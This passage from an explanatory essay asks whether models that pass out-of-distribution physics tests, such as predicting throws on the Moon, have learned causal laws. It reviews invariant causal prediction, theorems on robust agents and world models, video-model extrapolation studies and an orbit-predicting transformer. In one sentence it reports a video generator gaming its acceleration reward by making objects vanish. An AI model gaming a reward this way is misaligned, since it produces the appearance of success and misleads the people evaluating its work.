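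Testing at one new gravity is also uninformative when every wrong rule fails badly there. The fitted constant and the tangent are both far off on the Moon, but they fail in different ways on the way there. The table gives the error of each as a percentage of the true range:

| Gravity (m/s²) | Fitted constant | Tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 49% | 24% |
| 3.71 (Mars) | 62% | 39% |
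| 1.62 (Moon) | 83% | 70% |

The fitted constant's error grows from the start in proportion to the change in gravity, as expected of a rule that ignores gravity. The tangent's error stays small at first and then climbs. The true law's error would stay at zero throughout. The first two would look much alike if tested only at lunar gravity, and an average over many gravities would depend on which ones the tester included.

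How far away the Moon is depends on the training data. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a single prediction step in free flight, using a simplified linear model. The limit grows with the factor

√(1 + (g − μ)² / σ²)

where μ is the average training gravity and σ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. For training gravities centred on 9.8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 2, the factor for the Moon is 4.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 16.4. Models trained on different ranges are therefore easier to compare if the horizontal axis of the error plot shows distance in standard deviations.

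Moving the test gravity further from the training values can also change how hard the task is. Liu and colleagues trained a robot arm to catch a bouncing ball at gravities centred on 4 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its success rate had a peak at zero gravity, eight standard deviations below the training average. They attribute the peak to the ball not bouncing at zero gravity, which makes its path easy to predict. Strong gravity makes the ball bounce often and the task harder. Plotting a second success curve, for models trained at each test gravity, would separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity, because difficulty affects both curves while unfamiliar gravity affects only the original model's.

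## Does passing prove that a model is causal?

A model that predicts a landing at 61.7 metres on the Moon agrees with the causal law, but it may have reached that answer without using the causes. Some theorems come close to ruling this out for a model that succeeds in enough different worlds. However, a model can pass a Moon test with simple rules that don't refer to force or mass.

### Looking for what stays the same

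Haavelmo assumed that a causal relation survives changes elsewhere in the system. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse the idea and search for causes among the relations that survive. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, uses data from several environments and has three steps:

1. For every possible set of predictors, test whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments.
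2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the predictors that appear in every remaining set.

The basic version assumes a linear relation, which the range formula becomes after taking logarithms:

log R = 2 log v + log sin 2θ − log g

Suppose the data give the speed, angle, ball mass and local gravity for every throw, and the measured range has a small error. Each environment is a different thrower, with different habits in choosing speeds, angles and balls. The table shows whether each set of variables has the same relation to range for every thrower.

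| Set of predictors | Several throwers on Earth | Throwers on Earth and the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | No | No |
| Speed | No | No |
| Speed, angle | Yes | No |
| Speed, angle, mass | Yes | No |
| Speed, angle, gravity | Yes | Yes |
| Speed, angle, gravity, mass | Yes | Yes |
| **Reported causes** | Speed, angle | Speed, angle, gravity |

Mass appears in some of the surviving sets because adding a useless predictor to the right ones doesn't rule a set out. The third step removes mass because at least one surviving set doesn't include it. On Earth, the same step removes gravity, which never varies there.

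The method comes with a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(reported causes ⊆ true causes) ≥ 1 − α

The set of true direct causes has a stable relation to the outcome, so the tests discard it with probability at most α. If it survives, every predictor on the reported list is a true cause, because the list contains only predictors that belong to every surviving set. With α at 5%, the whole list is therefore correct at least 95% of the time, although it may leave out some causes. A single environment always gives an empty list, apart from test errors, and in principle adding environments can only lengthen it.

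Peters and colleagues checked the guarantee on simulated data from 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. Their method kept the rate of false causes at about 5% or less. All the methods they compared it with had error rates of 40% or more in some settings.

The guarantee requires that nothing except the listed causes changes how the outcome comes about. If the data had no column for gravity, moving to the Moon would break this condition, because the same speed and angle would give a different range. Every set in the table would then fail, and the method would report no causes, which is safe because it makes no false claim.

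A Moon test is less thorough than invariant causal prediction, which tests every possible set of predictors and keeps only the predictors common to all the sets that pass. A Moon test checks one trained model in one or two new worlds, and a model that works in several environments may still use a predictor that isn't a cause. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs a classifier that is 100% accurate in two training environments and fails in a third. The feature it uses has the same distribution within each class in both training environments, which is a common invariance condition. Requiring this condition selects the wrong feature because the distribution of the true cause differs between the two environments.

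### Agents that do well under every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision that earns a payoff. The agent's *regret* is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that if the agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone.

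A simple bet shows how decisions can reveal this much. An agent bets on whether a ball will land short of a 30-metre line or beyond it, and wins a point if it is right. On Earth the ball always lands short. On another planet it lands beyond the line with some probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The tester announces that the throw will take place on the other planet with probability q and otherwise on Earth, so the chance of a long throw is q times p. A perfect agent bets on "short" while this chance is below one half and on "long" when it is above. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, the observer can work out that p is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8, without seeing a throw.

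Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. It needs several assumptions:

- The tester tells the agent what has changed, and the agent does not retrain.
- The agent does well under every "local" change to every variable that affects the payoff, including variables it cannot see. A local change fixes a variable at some value or alters it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as doubling it. The set also includes random mixtures of these changes and the loss of some of the agent's inputs.
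- The agent's decision does not affect the environment.
- The best decision depends on the environment.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions.

The exceptions are causes that don't change the best decision. Suppose gusts of wind scatter the landings more widely but don't change the average range. An agent scored on squared error should predict the average with or without gusts, so its predictions can't show that gusts affect the landings.

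The reconstruction is exact for a perfect agent. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these changes.

Telling the agent what has changed makes the theorem apply more widely, though it may look like an unfair advantage. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent able to cope without being told could ignore the information, so the theorem covers it too. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, still calls the set-up unnatural, because real agents have to detect changes with senses that are themselves part of the world.

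The post also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a separate model and consults it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point. It adds that the reconstruction assumes unlimited exact questions about the agent's decision rule, and that how many ordinary observations would be enough is still an open problem.

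Later work removed some of the restrictions. The original theorem covers a model that predicts where a ball will land, because the prediction doesn't move the ball. It doesn't cover a robot that throws the ball. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment.

### New goals are not new worlds

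A robot could also show its versatility by hitting many different targets on Earth. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study this kind of success, in which the goals vary and the environment stays the same. They prove that an agent able to reach goals with many steps must encode the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in one state leads to another. If P is the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goals and δ the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

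√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, goals of up to 51 steps and a failure rate of 10%, an observer could recover the probability to within about 10.5 percentage points. An agent needs a more accurate model to achieve longer goals, but an agent that only pursues immediate results need not encode one at all. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

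The model they recover describes one environment. For the ball-throwing robot, it would predict where each throw lands on Earth, and the fitted formula R = 0.102 v² sin 2θ is enough for that. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than handling new goals. A robot that hits every target on Earth has therefore not shown that it could hit one on the Moon.

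In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxes the conditions further. His agents may act partly at random, need only do well on average, and may see only part of the environment. When the agents see all of it, an observer can approximately recover the effects of their actions but generally not the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose a gust carried one throw to 12 metres, and we ask where that same throw would have landed at a steeper angle. The answer depends on how that gust would have affected the steeper throw, which can't be determined from how often throws at each angle reach each distance.

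### How much does one Moon show?

A single lunar test sets one variable, gravity, to one new value, which is far less than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. If speed, angle, mass and gravity could each take just ten values, there would be 10,000 ways to fix all four, not counting random mixtures of those settings.

The theorem's causal model is also weaker than a physical law. The theorem assumes that every variable has finitely many possible values, so its causal model is in effect a set of tables giving the probability of each outcome for each combination of causes. An agent that does well at ten gravities must encode the right ranges for those ten, but it need not encode the formula, and the theorem guarantees nothing about an eleventh gravity.

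Here is a rule that is exactly right on both Earth and the Moon:

R = (0.719 − 0.0629 g) v² sin 2θ

The model replaces the curve 1/g with the straight line through its values at g = 9.81 and 1.62 m/s². On Mars, where gravity is 3.71 m/s², it predicts that the standard throw at 10 metres per second and 45 degrees will land after 48.6 metres, but the correct distance is 27.0 metres. On Jupiter, it predicts that the ball will land behind the thrower.

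A model trained only on Earth would be unlikely to find this line, because nothing in its data indicates the right value for the Moon. A single correct prediction for the Moon is therefore evidence for the law. It rules out the fitted constant and the tangent, and any other wrong rule would need luck to pass. A correct prediction for Mars would also eliminate the straight line, and each additional gravity tested would eliminate more curves. Nayebi notes a similar general limit, that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

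### A rule that keeps acceleration constant

Some rules work for free fall at every gravity and still leave out most of the physics. Suppose a model sees the height y of a ball in successive video frames and predicts the next height from the last three:

y(t+1) = 3y(t) − 3y(t−1) + y(t−2)

The rule assumes that acceleration doesn't change. The combination y(t) − 2y(t−1) + y(t−2) measures how much the ball's speed changed between the last two steps. If the same change happens again, then

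y(t+1) − 2y(t) + y(t−1) = y(t) − 2y(t−1) + y(t−2)

and solving for y(t+1) gives the rule.

For a ball dropped from 10 metres on the Moon, frames one second apart show heights of 10, 9.19 and 6.76 metres. The rule correctly predicts 2.71 metres for the next frame. For a drop from 50 metres on Earth, the heights are 50, 45.1 and 30.4 metres, and the rule also correctly predicts the next height, 5.9 metres. It doesn't need the value of g, because the first three frames already contain the effect of gravity. It would work on any planet without air, until the ball hits the ground.

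The rule would pass a Moon test that supplies a few frames of the fall, and the pass would be justified in a limited sense, because constant acceleration is a genuine law of free fall and much more general than the fitted constant. But the rule describes the motion without its causes, so it can't predict what happens when the forces change during the flight. For example, it would predict that a ball continues through the floor instead of bouncing.

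Air resistance also exposes the rule if the test runs long enough. Suppose drag limits a ball's falling speed on Earth to 10 metres per second. Given three frames half a second apart, starting at release, the rule predicts that the ball will fall 35.8 metres in the first three seconds. The correct distance is 23.0 metres, because drag has almost cancelled the ball's acceleration by then.

A test of predictions only one frame ahead could miss this failure. At 30 frames per second, the rule's error for the same ball never exceeds 0.3 millimetres per step if the tester supplies the true heights at each step. Measurement noise would hide such a small error, especially since the rule amplifies noise. Independent errors of 1 centimetre in the three heights produce a typical error of 4.4 centimetres in the prediction.

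A tester can also separate this rule from the law by stating the height and the gravity before the ball moves and asking how long the fall will take. A model that has learned the effect of g can answer, but the constant-acceleration rule has no frames to work from.

### Passing with help

A model can also pass because the supposedly new world was in its training data. A few lunar throws would be enough for it to fit a straight line through the results for Earth and the Moon, and it would then pass a lunar test perfectly without learning the law. This is hard to rule out for language models, whose training text may well include descriptions of the Moon. One remedy is to test at several gravities that match no familiar planet, such as 6.4 m/s², because a smooth curve through the known planets could still give nearly the right answer at one of them.

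The designer may also have supplied the law, as Longa and Henriques did for their Jupiter video. Giving the network v²/g as an input is a less obvious way of supplying part of it. The model's lunar prediction is then partly the work of the person who chose the input, though such a model may be exactly what an engineer wants.

### When the causes are hidden in the images

Invariant causal prediction starts with a table of speeds, angles and gravities, but a video model has to extract these from pixels. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) shows that success across environments can't guarantee that the model extracts the right variables.

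In their set-up, hidden causes produce both an outcome and a set of observations, such as images. The learner sees both. Its first part turns the observations into internal variables, and its second part predicts the outcome from those variables. The experimenter can set all the hidden causes to any values, as often as desired. Bing and colleagues prove that if the learner minimizes its worst error over all these interventions, the two parts together must form the correct predictor. But the internal variables can be any reversible transformation of the true causes, because the second part can undo that transformation.

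For the ball, a model might store the angle, the gravity and the quantity a = v²/g in place of the speed. It would then predict

R = a sin 2θ

This is correct on every planet, and no test of its predictions could distinguish it from a model that stores speed. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing the stored gravity inside the model while leaving *a* alone. The predicted range would stay the same, although changing gravity in the real world would change the actual range.

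Requiring a linear relation between the true causes and the outcome does not solve the problem. Bing and colleagues show that, with several hidden causes and one outcome, linearity constrains only one direction of the internal variables, and the rest can still be scrambled. They conclude that learning the causes from invariance requires further assumptions. They also note that the scrambling is harmless if the only aim is to predict well under shifts. Passing on many planets can therefore support the claim that a video model predicts lunar motion correctly, but showing that the model has a separate internal variable for gravity requires other evidence.

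The proof also assumes unlimited data and environments, but real training covers a limited range. Bing and colleagues point out that extending a nonlinear function beyond that range requires strong assumptions about its form.

### Can a model learn causes by watching?

Many of the models in these tests train on recordings, without intervening in what they observe. Researchers disagree about whether such passive training can produce causal knowledge at all.

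One reason to doubt that passing proves a model is causal is that the joint distribution of two correlated variables usually does not, on its own, show which causes which. Richens and Everitt cite the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. They also stress that rewarding an agent for robustness can't make it learn a causal model that its training data do not determine.

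Another difficulty is that ordinary training mixes data from many sources without labeling which environment each example came from. Peters and colleagues find that merging environments makes fewer causes identifiable, and merging all of them leaves none identifiable. Adding more worlds to the mixture may not help, because the best prediction for a throw on an unspecified world is an average across the worlds, which can be wrong for every one of them.

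Defenders of passive training reply that a model can often infer the missing label. A few frames of video show how fast a ball accelerates, and a black daytime sky suggests the Moon. Recordings also contain other people's experiments, such as someone deliberately throwing the same ball at different speeds, and a viewer can learn from the results. Invariant causal prediction can use changes that someone else made, even if what changed is unknown, as long as the data are grouped by environment.

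Text offers even more because it includes reports of experiments and the conclusions people drew from them. Most people who know that a hammer and a feather fall together on the Moon learned it by reading about it or watching it. Sceptics doubt that a model trained to reproduce such statements will apply them reliably in unfamiliar situations.

Richens and Everitt discuss an encouraging experiment by Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. The network had learned something it could use much like a causal model.

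Othello is an easier case than gravity, however, because the list of moves determines the board. A recording of throws on Earth does not determine how range depends on g. Letting a robot make the throws itself would not fix this, because it could choose the speed and angle but not the gravity.

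## Do video models trained on simulated motion learn the law?

Kang and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested whether a video model can learn laws of motion from video alone. They trained their models from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew exactly which motions the training videos contained. Only the encoder and decoder that compress the videos had been trained on real footage.

The simulator draws coloured balls in a flat world 10 units wide. Each video has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart, and shows one of three motions:

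- Uniform motion: a ball moves sideways at constant speed.
- Collision: two balls of different sizes and speeds meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy.
- Parabola: a ball starts out moving sideways and falls under gravity.

For each motion the team generated sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. They trained networks with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million weights, plus one with 456 million for uniform motion. All were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it from all the frames together, in steps, until a video remains. Each model received the first three frames and generated the other 29.

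To score a video, the team's software finds the centre of each ball from its coloured pixels and calculates its velocity from frame to frame. The error is the average difference from the simulator's velocity:

e = (1 / N|T|) · Σ |v − v̂|

Here v is the measured velocity and v̂ the true one, and the sum runs over all N balls and |T| usable frames. For collisions, only frames after the impact count. Even the true videos of uniform motion have an error of 0.010, because the measurement is slightly inexact.

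### A gap that scale did not close

Larger models trained on more videos were more accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range. In uniform motion, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with 30,000 videos to 0.012 for the 310-million-weight model with 3 million, which is close to the limit of the measurement. Outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427. A speed error that large throughout the 2.9 seconds the model generates would put the ball 1.2 units from its correct position, compared with 0.03 units for an error of 0.012.

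Uniform motion is about the easiest law there is. A model could predict every position from the previous two:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1)

The rule has no constant for the models to get wrong, and it needs only two of the three frames. Yet more data did not reliably bring the models closer to it. For the 89.5-million-weight model, the error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The 456-million-weight model did no better than the smaller ones. Longer training is unlikely to help either, since a model trained for three times as many steps performed about the same.

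However, the extra videos came from the same range of speeds and sizes, so they covered that range more densely without extending it. The experiment therefore shows that more data from the same range was not enough, but it doesn't show whether a wider range would help.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by leaving gaps in the training data. In one set, the balls moved at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, with nothing in between. When the model was then shown a ball at a middle speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down towards one of the two training ranges. A model trained with a narrower gap got most of the missing speeds right. Adding back part of the missing range also helped, even with the total number of videos unchanged. In collisions, the models handled missing combinations of speeds well if training combinations surrounded them, but made large errors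 beyond the outer edge of the training data.

All of these are input-range shifts. The main test changed the balls' radius, their speed or both, and gravity was the same in every parabola. Even a perfect score would therefore not have shown that a model could predict a fall on the Moon. The failure still shows that the models had not learned the law of inertia in a general form.

The team concludes on its project page that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". That claim is broader than the evidence, which covers one type of model and up to 456 million weights. However, pretraining on internet video did not solve the problem in a second model, Stable Video Diffusion. Even after further training, its error outside the training range was more than twice that of the 89.5-million-weight model trained from scratch.

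### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when every object was familiar and only the combination was new. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other object types, which gives 70 combinations. The team kept 10 combinations for testing and trained the 456-million-weight model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. Ten people judged by intuition whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

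| Training combinations | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of combinations. That is plausible, because the set of six already included every pair of object types, yet training on it still gave poor results on new scenes. But the number of videos grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Model size also mattered, since 24% of the videos from the 89.5-million-weight model were still implausible after training on all 60 combinations.

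A plausible video can also be wrong. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a one-pixel difference, so a generated ball may go through when the real one gets stuck, and both videos look fine. The raters judged only whether the motion looked possible.

Smaller experiments tested whether the models could combine motions learned from separate videos. One training set contained videos of a blue square moving past a stationary red ball, and others of the red ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The model correctly generated both objects moving at once. In another experiment, the model learned collisions and bounces from separate videos and joined them into one sequence. But when the training data never showed a red ball bouncing, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

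### Copying the nearest example

The vanishing ball fits what Kang and colleagues call *case-based* generalization, in which a model handles a new situation by imitating a similar training example instead of applying a rule. In their clearest test, they trained two models on videos of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. The first model's videos showed only balls moving from left to right. The second model was trained on the same videos and their mirror images, so half of its balls moved left. They then gave both models the opening frames of videos with slower balls, at speeds of 1.0 to 2.5.

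The first model made the slow balls go too fast. The second sometimes made a ball moving slowly to the right turn round and move left, though no ball in the training videos ever changed direction in mid-flight.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treats a mirrored video as the closest match. If so, it isn't comparing velocities alone, because a ball moving right at 1.0 differs by only 1.5 from the slowest rightward ball in training but by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. The model may instead register a slow ball's direction only weakly, because at this speed the ball moves less than three pixels during the opening frames. Mirroring was also standard in the main experiments, so reversals may account for part of the error there.

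To find out which features determine the match, the team paired features in training and swapped the pairs in the test. These are correlation shifts. After training on red balls and blue squares, for example, the model received a blue ball and turned it into a blue square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests. Comparing the features two at a time gave an order of priority:

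colour > size > velocity > shape

The preferences in this order vary in strength. Colour strongly overrode velocity. After training on fast blue and slow red balls, the model made a slow blue ball speed up well beyond its speed in the opening frames. The model usually preserved both size and velocity, with a slight preference for size at the extremes. In a control experiment with only red balls, the model produced accurate speeds, so the conflict with colour caused the speed errors.

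The order may depend more on pixels than on physics. Kang and colleagues propose that the model keeps whichever feature would take the most pixel changes to replace. Changing a ball's colour alters every pixel on its surface, whereas turning it into a square mostly alters the corners. They tested this with balls and rings, where changing the shape means filling or emptying the middle. The model no longer always kept the colour, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

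A related bias towards familiar events appears when video generators continue real footage. For *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of accidents, such as a child starting to stumble, and cut each one when the accident became unavoidable. They then had four large video generators continue a subset of the clips. According to human raters, the continuations matched the real event in only 6.8% to 14.0% of cases, depending on the generator, and tended to return to routine activity.

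A written warning of the coming accident, which another AI model inferred from the opening footage, raised the best generator's match rate from 14.0% to 62.2%. The other three gained far less. For one of them, matches rose from 6.8% to 19.4% while the share of physically realistic videos fell from 21.2% to 7.7%, so the warning did not make its motion more believable. In this study, "out of distribution" means a departure from routine. The child falls under ordinary gravity, and the study does not vary a parameter or the range of speeds in a controlled way, so it does not replicate or refute Kang and colleagues' result.

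### Colour against observed gravity

Kang and colleagues set colour against speed but not against gravity. *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) set colour against gravity, using videos of an object falling from rest. In training, red objects always fell under weak gravity, between 0.003 and 0.025 in the simulation's units, and blue objects under strong gravity, between 0.045 and 0.067. The model could therefore predict a fall from either the motion it had observed or the colour.

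For the test, the researchers took 64 falls and rendered each in 11 colours from red to blue. The model saw 32 frames of each video and generated the rest. The researchers then calculated gravity from the motion in all 704 generated videos.

The falls followed the observed motion. An object falling under weak gravity continued to do so even when it was blue, and one falling under strong gravity continued to fall fast even when it was red. Colour shifted the strength of gravity somewhat within each range but never into the other range. Some shifts exceeded 0.002, the researchers' limit for an accurate fall, but the gap between the ranges is ten times that limit.

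The same team got a different result with a mass bouncing on a spring, where red was paired with slow oscillation and blue with fast. With the strongest conflicting colours, three separately trained models followed the colour in 67 of 192 videos. These models received only eight frames of motion, or 0.4 seconds, while a slow oscillation takes more than two seconds. Models that received 65 frames were less influenced by the misleading colour. The amount of visible motion may therefore explain why the falling objects followed their observed gravity, and why colour overrode speed in Kang and colleagues' three-frame test. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the falling-object result comes from a single trained model.

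Even in the spring task, colour does not always take priority over motion. When the mass was purple, halfway between the two training colours, its observed motion often determined its colour in the generated video, with fast masses turning blue and slow ones red. The model had learned which colour went with which motion and could predict either from the other.

Wang and colleagues also examined whether a model that had generated the wrong motion still contained the correct one internally. They compared the network's internal activity for falling objects with matching and conflicting colours, and derived a small edit that depended only on the desired gravity. Applying this edit early in the network produced the desired gravity to within 0.002 in 61 of 64 new tests. But in every test the edit also shifted the object's colour towards the one paired with that gravity, so the result does not show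 that the model represents gravity separately from colour.

The order of training strongly affected whether the model followed motion or colour. The team took a pretrained video model with 1.3 billion weights and trained one copy directly on the red and blue springs. They trained a second copy first on grey springs, where colour gave no clue to the speed, and then on the coloured ones. When colour and motion conflicted, the first copy followed the motion in 9.4% of tests and the second in 80.5%. The two did about equally well when colour and motion agreed, so a test without conflicts would hardly have distinguished them.

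The falling-object experiment shows that a model can continue a fall at a familiar gravity despite a misleading cue. It is not a Moon test, because both ranges of gravity appeared in training and only their pairing with colour was new. The experiment does not show how a model would handle a gravity between or beyond those ranges.

### Models that extrapolate better

Kang and colleagues' results may not generalize to other video models, because the type they tested may be poorly suited to the task. Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on videos of five balls bouncing in a box, where each collision affects the next. Models that generated all frames together became less accurate as the chain of collisions grew. Models that generated the frames in order, each from the ones before, lost almost no accuracy. Adding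 noise-removal steps did not close the gap, but adding layers to the network helped.

This could explain some of the implausible PHYRE videos, which also involve chains of collisions. The 456-million-weight model has 28 layers and the 89.5-million-weight model only 12, which is consistent with the larger model's better results. But the same explanation cannot explain the failure in uniform motion. With a single ball, Diaz Chao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two ways of generating frames, and they did not test speeds outside the training range.

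A lack of information about the starting state is not a good explanation for the error outside the training range either. Kang and colleagues gave some collision models the initial state as numbers and others a description in words. Neither addition reduced the error, and the descriptions increased it considerably.

Rewarding correct motion helps to some extent. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Open-Sora, a public video generator, on 50,000 simulated videos of falling, thrown and sliding objects, then trained it further with a reward for keeping acceleration constant, which is the rule that predicts each height from the previous three. Without a second reward for keeping the object's appearance consistent, the model learned to make objects disappear, which satisfied the first reward because a missing object has no changes in acceleration.

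The velocity error fell from 0.423 to 0.382 for greater heights, higher speeds and steeper ramps than in training, and from 0.279 to 0.263 within the training range. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions therefore narrowed but remained large. Some tests also varied friction by up to 25%, a small parameter shift, but gravity was 9.81 m/s² throughout.

The largest improvement on Kang and colleagues' own test comes from Lin, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Physical Video Generation with Diffusion Timestep Tokens via Reinforcement Learning*. They converted each frame into 16 symbols and trained a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to predict the symbols of the next frame. The training and test videos cover the same three motions, and the test uses the same unfamiliar speeds and sizes. The table compares its velocity errors with those of the 310-million-weight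 diffusion model:

| Motion | Diffusion, familiar | Diffusion, unfamiliar | Lin and colleagues, familiar | Lin and colleagues, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Parabola | 0.035 | 0.337 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Collision | 0.015 | 0.161 | 0.048 | 0.051 |

*PhysWeep* (2026), a test for video generators, defines the *extrapolation gap* as the error outside the usual range minus the error inside it. It applies this measure to physical parameters requested from a generator, but the gap can also be calculated for velocity errors. For uniform motion, the gap is 0.415 for the diffusion model and 0.043 for Lin and colleagues' model.

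The improvement came at least partly from a second stage of training, in which Lin and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the simulator's true velocities and radii. The videos in this stage had speeds and sizes just outside the range of the first stage, so the model had already been rewarded for extrapolating before the final test, which went further outside that range.

Several other things changed at once, including the model's size, its earlier training on text and the way it represents images. A version with 1.5 billion weights had an error of 0.271 at unfamiliar speeds and sizes in uniform motion, not far from the diffusion models' errors. Another version, which used symbols for separate image patches, also had errors several times larger than the best model's. The results do show that a model that generates video need not fail this input-range test, although gravity never varied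 here either.

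## Does predicting orbits require Newton's law?

The video models that had not learned the law of inertia made wrong predictions once a ball moved at an unfamiliar speed. With planets, a model can predict almost perfectly and still leave open what it has learned, because there are two good ways to predict an orbit. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and gave a rule for how the planet's speed changes along it. Isaac Newton later derived these patterns from a force between the two bodies:

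F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. For a single planet and its star, Kepler's geometry and Newton's force give the same positions.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning to predict orbits well leads a model to learn Newton's law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets and one star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The simulation left out the planets' tiny pull on each other. The transformer had 109 million weights and learned to predict the next position in a sequence, with a week or six months between positions.

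On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. This slightly overstates the model's skill, because guessing that each planet stays where it was already accounts for about 99.8% of the variation around an orbit's average position. But the transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of this guess when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

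### The inductive bias probe

When a few examples fit many rules, every learner favours some of those rules over others. This preference is its *inductive bias*. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model with a Newtonian view of the planets should favour rules that depend on the Newtonian *state*, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Their *inductive bias probe* tests this in five steps:

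1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components.
2. Calculate that quantity for one moment in each of 100 solar systems.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples, which means training it further to predict the new quantity.
4. Repeat with other invented quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Give every copy the same new sequences and compare its answers for pairs of moments.

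If the copies extrapolate from the state, each copy should give similar answers for two moments with nearly the same state, and usually different answers for moments with very different states. The researchers compare the pattern of answers with that of a simple oracle that receives the true state and learns from the same examples. They don't score accuracy, because 100 examples are consistent with several reasonable rules. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

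The probe differs from a Moon test, which would test the model on the same task in a new world. The probe tested it on a new task, using systems from the same range of star masses as the training systems, so there was no parameter shift. This is the distinction between new goals and new worlds in the theorems on causal models.

Vafa and colleagues also probed models trained on Othello games. These models almost always produced legal moves, but they did not use the board as the basis for new tasks. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves correct, so they had learned enough of the board for their original task. Models with better probe scores also tended to do better on new tasks, such as judging which colour held more squares, so the probe measures something useful in practice.

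### Five formulas for one force

The force on a planet is a simple function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the transformer to predict it. In the first version, they used the orbits of the Sun's eight planets and gave the transformer the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted both the direction and the magnitude of the force poorly.

For a larger version, they used 10,000 systems with one planet each and asked only for the strength of the force. They then ran a *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on the transformer's predictions. They ran it on five random samples, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas:

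| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search applied to an oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is somewhat more than the formulas support. One fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set. A formula search always returns a formula, and when no short one fits well, small differences between samples can change which poorly fitting formula it returns. The table is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the model contained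 five different laws.

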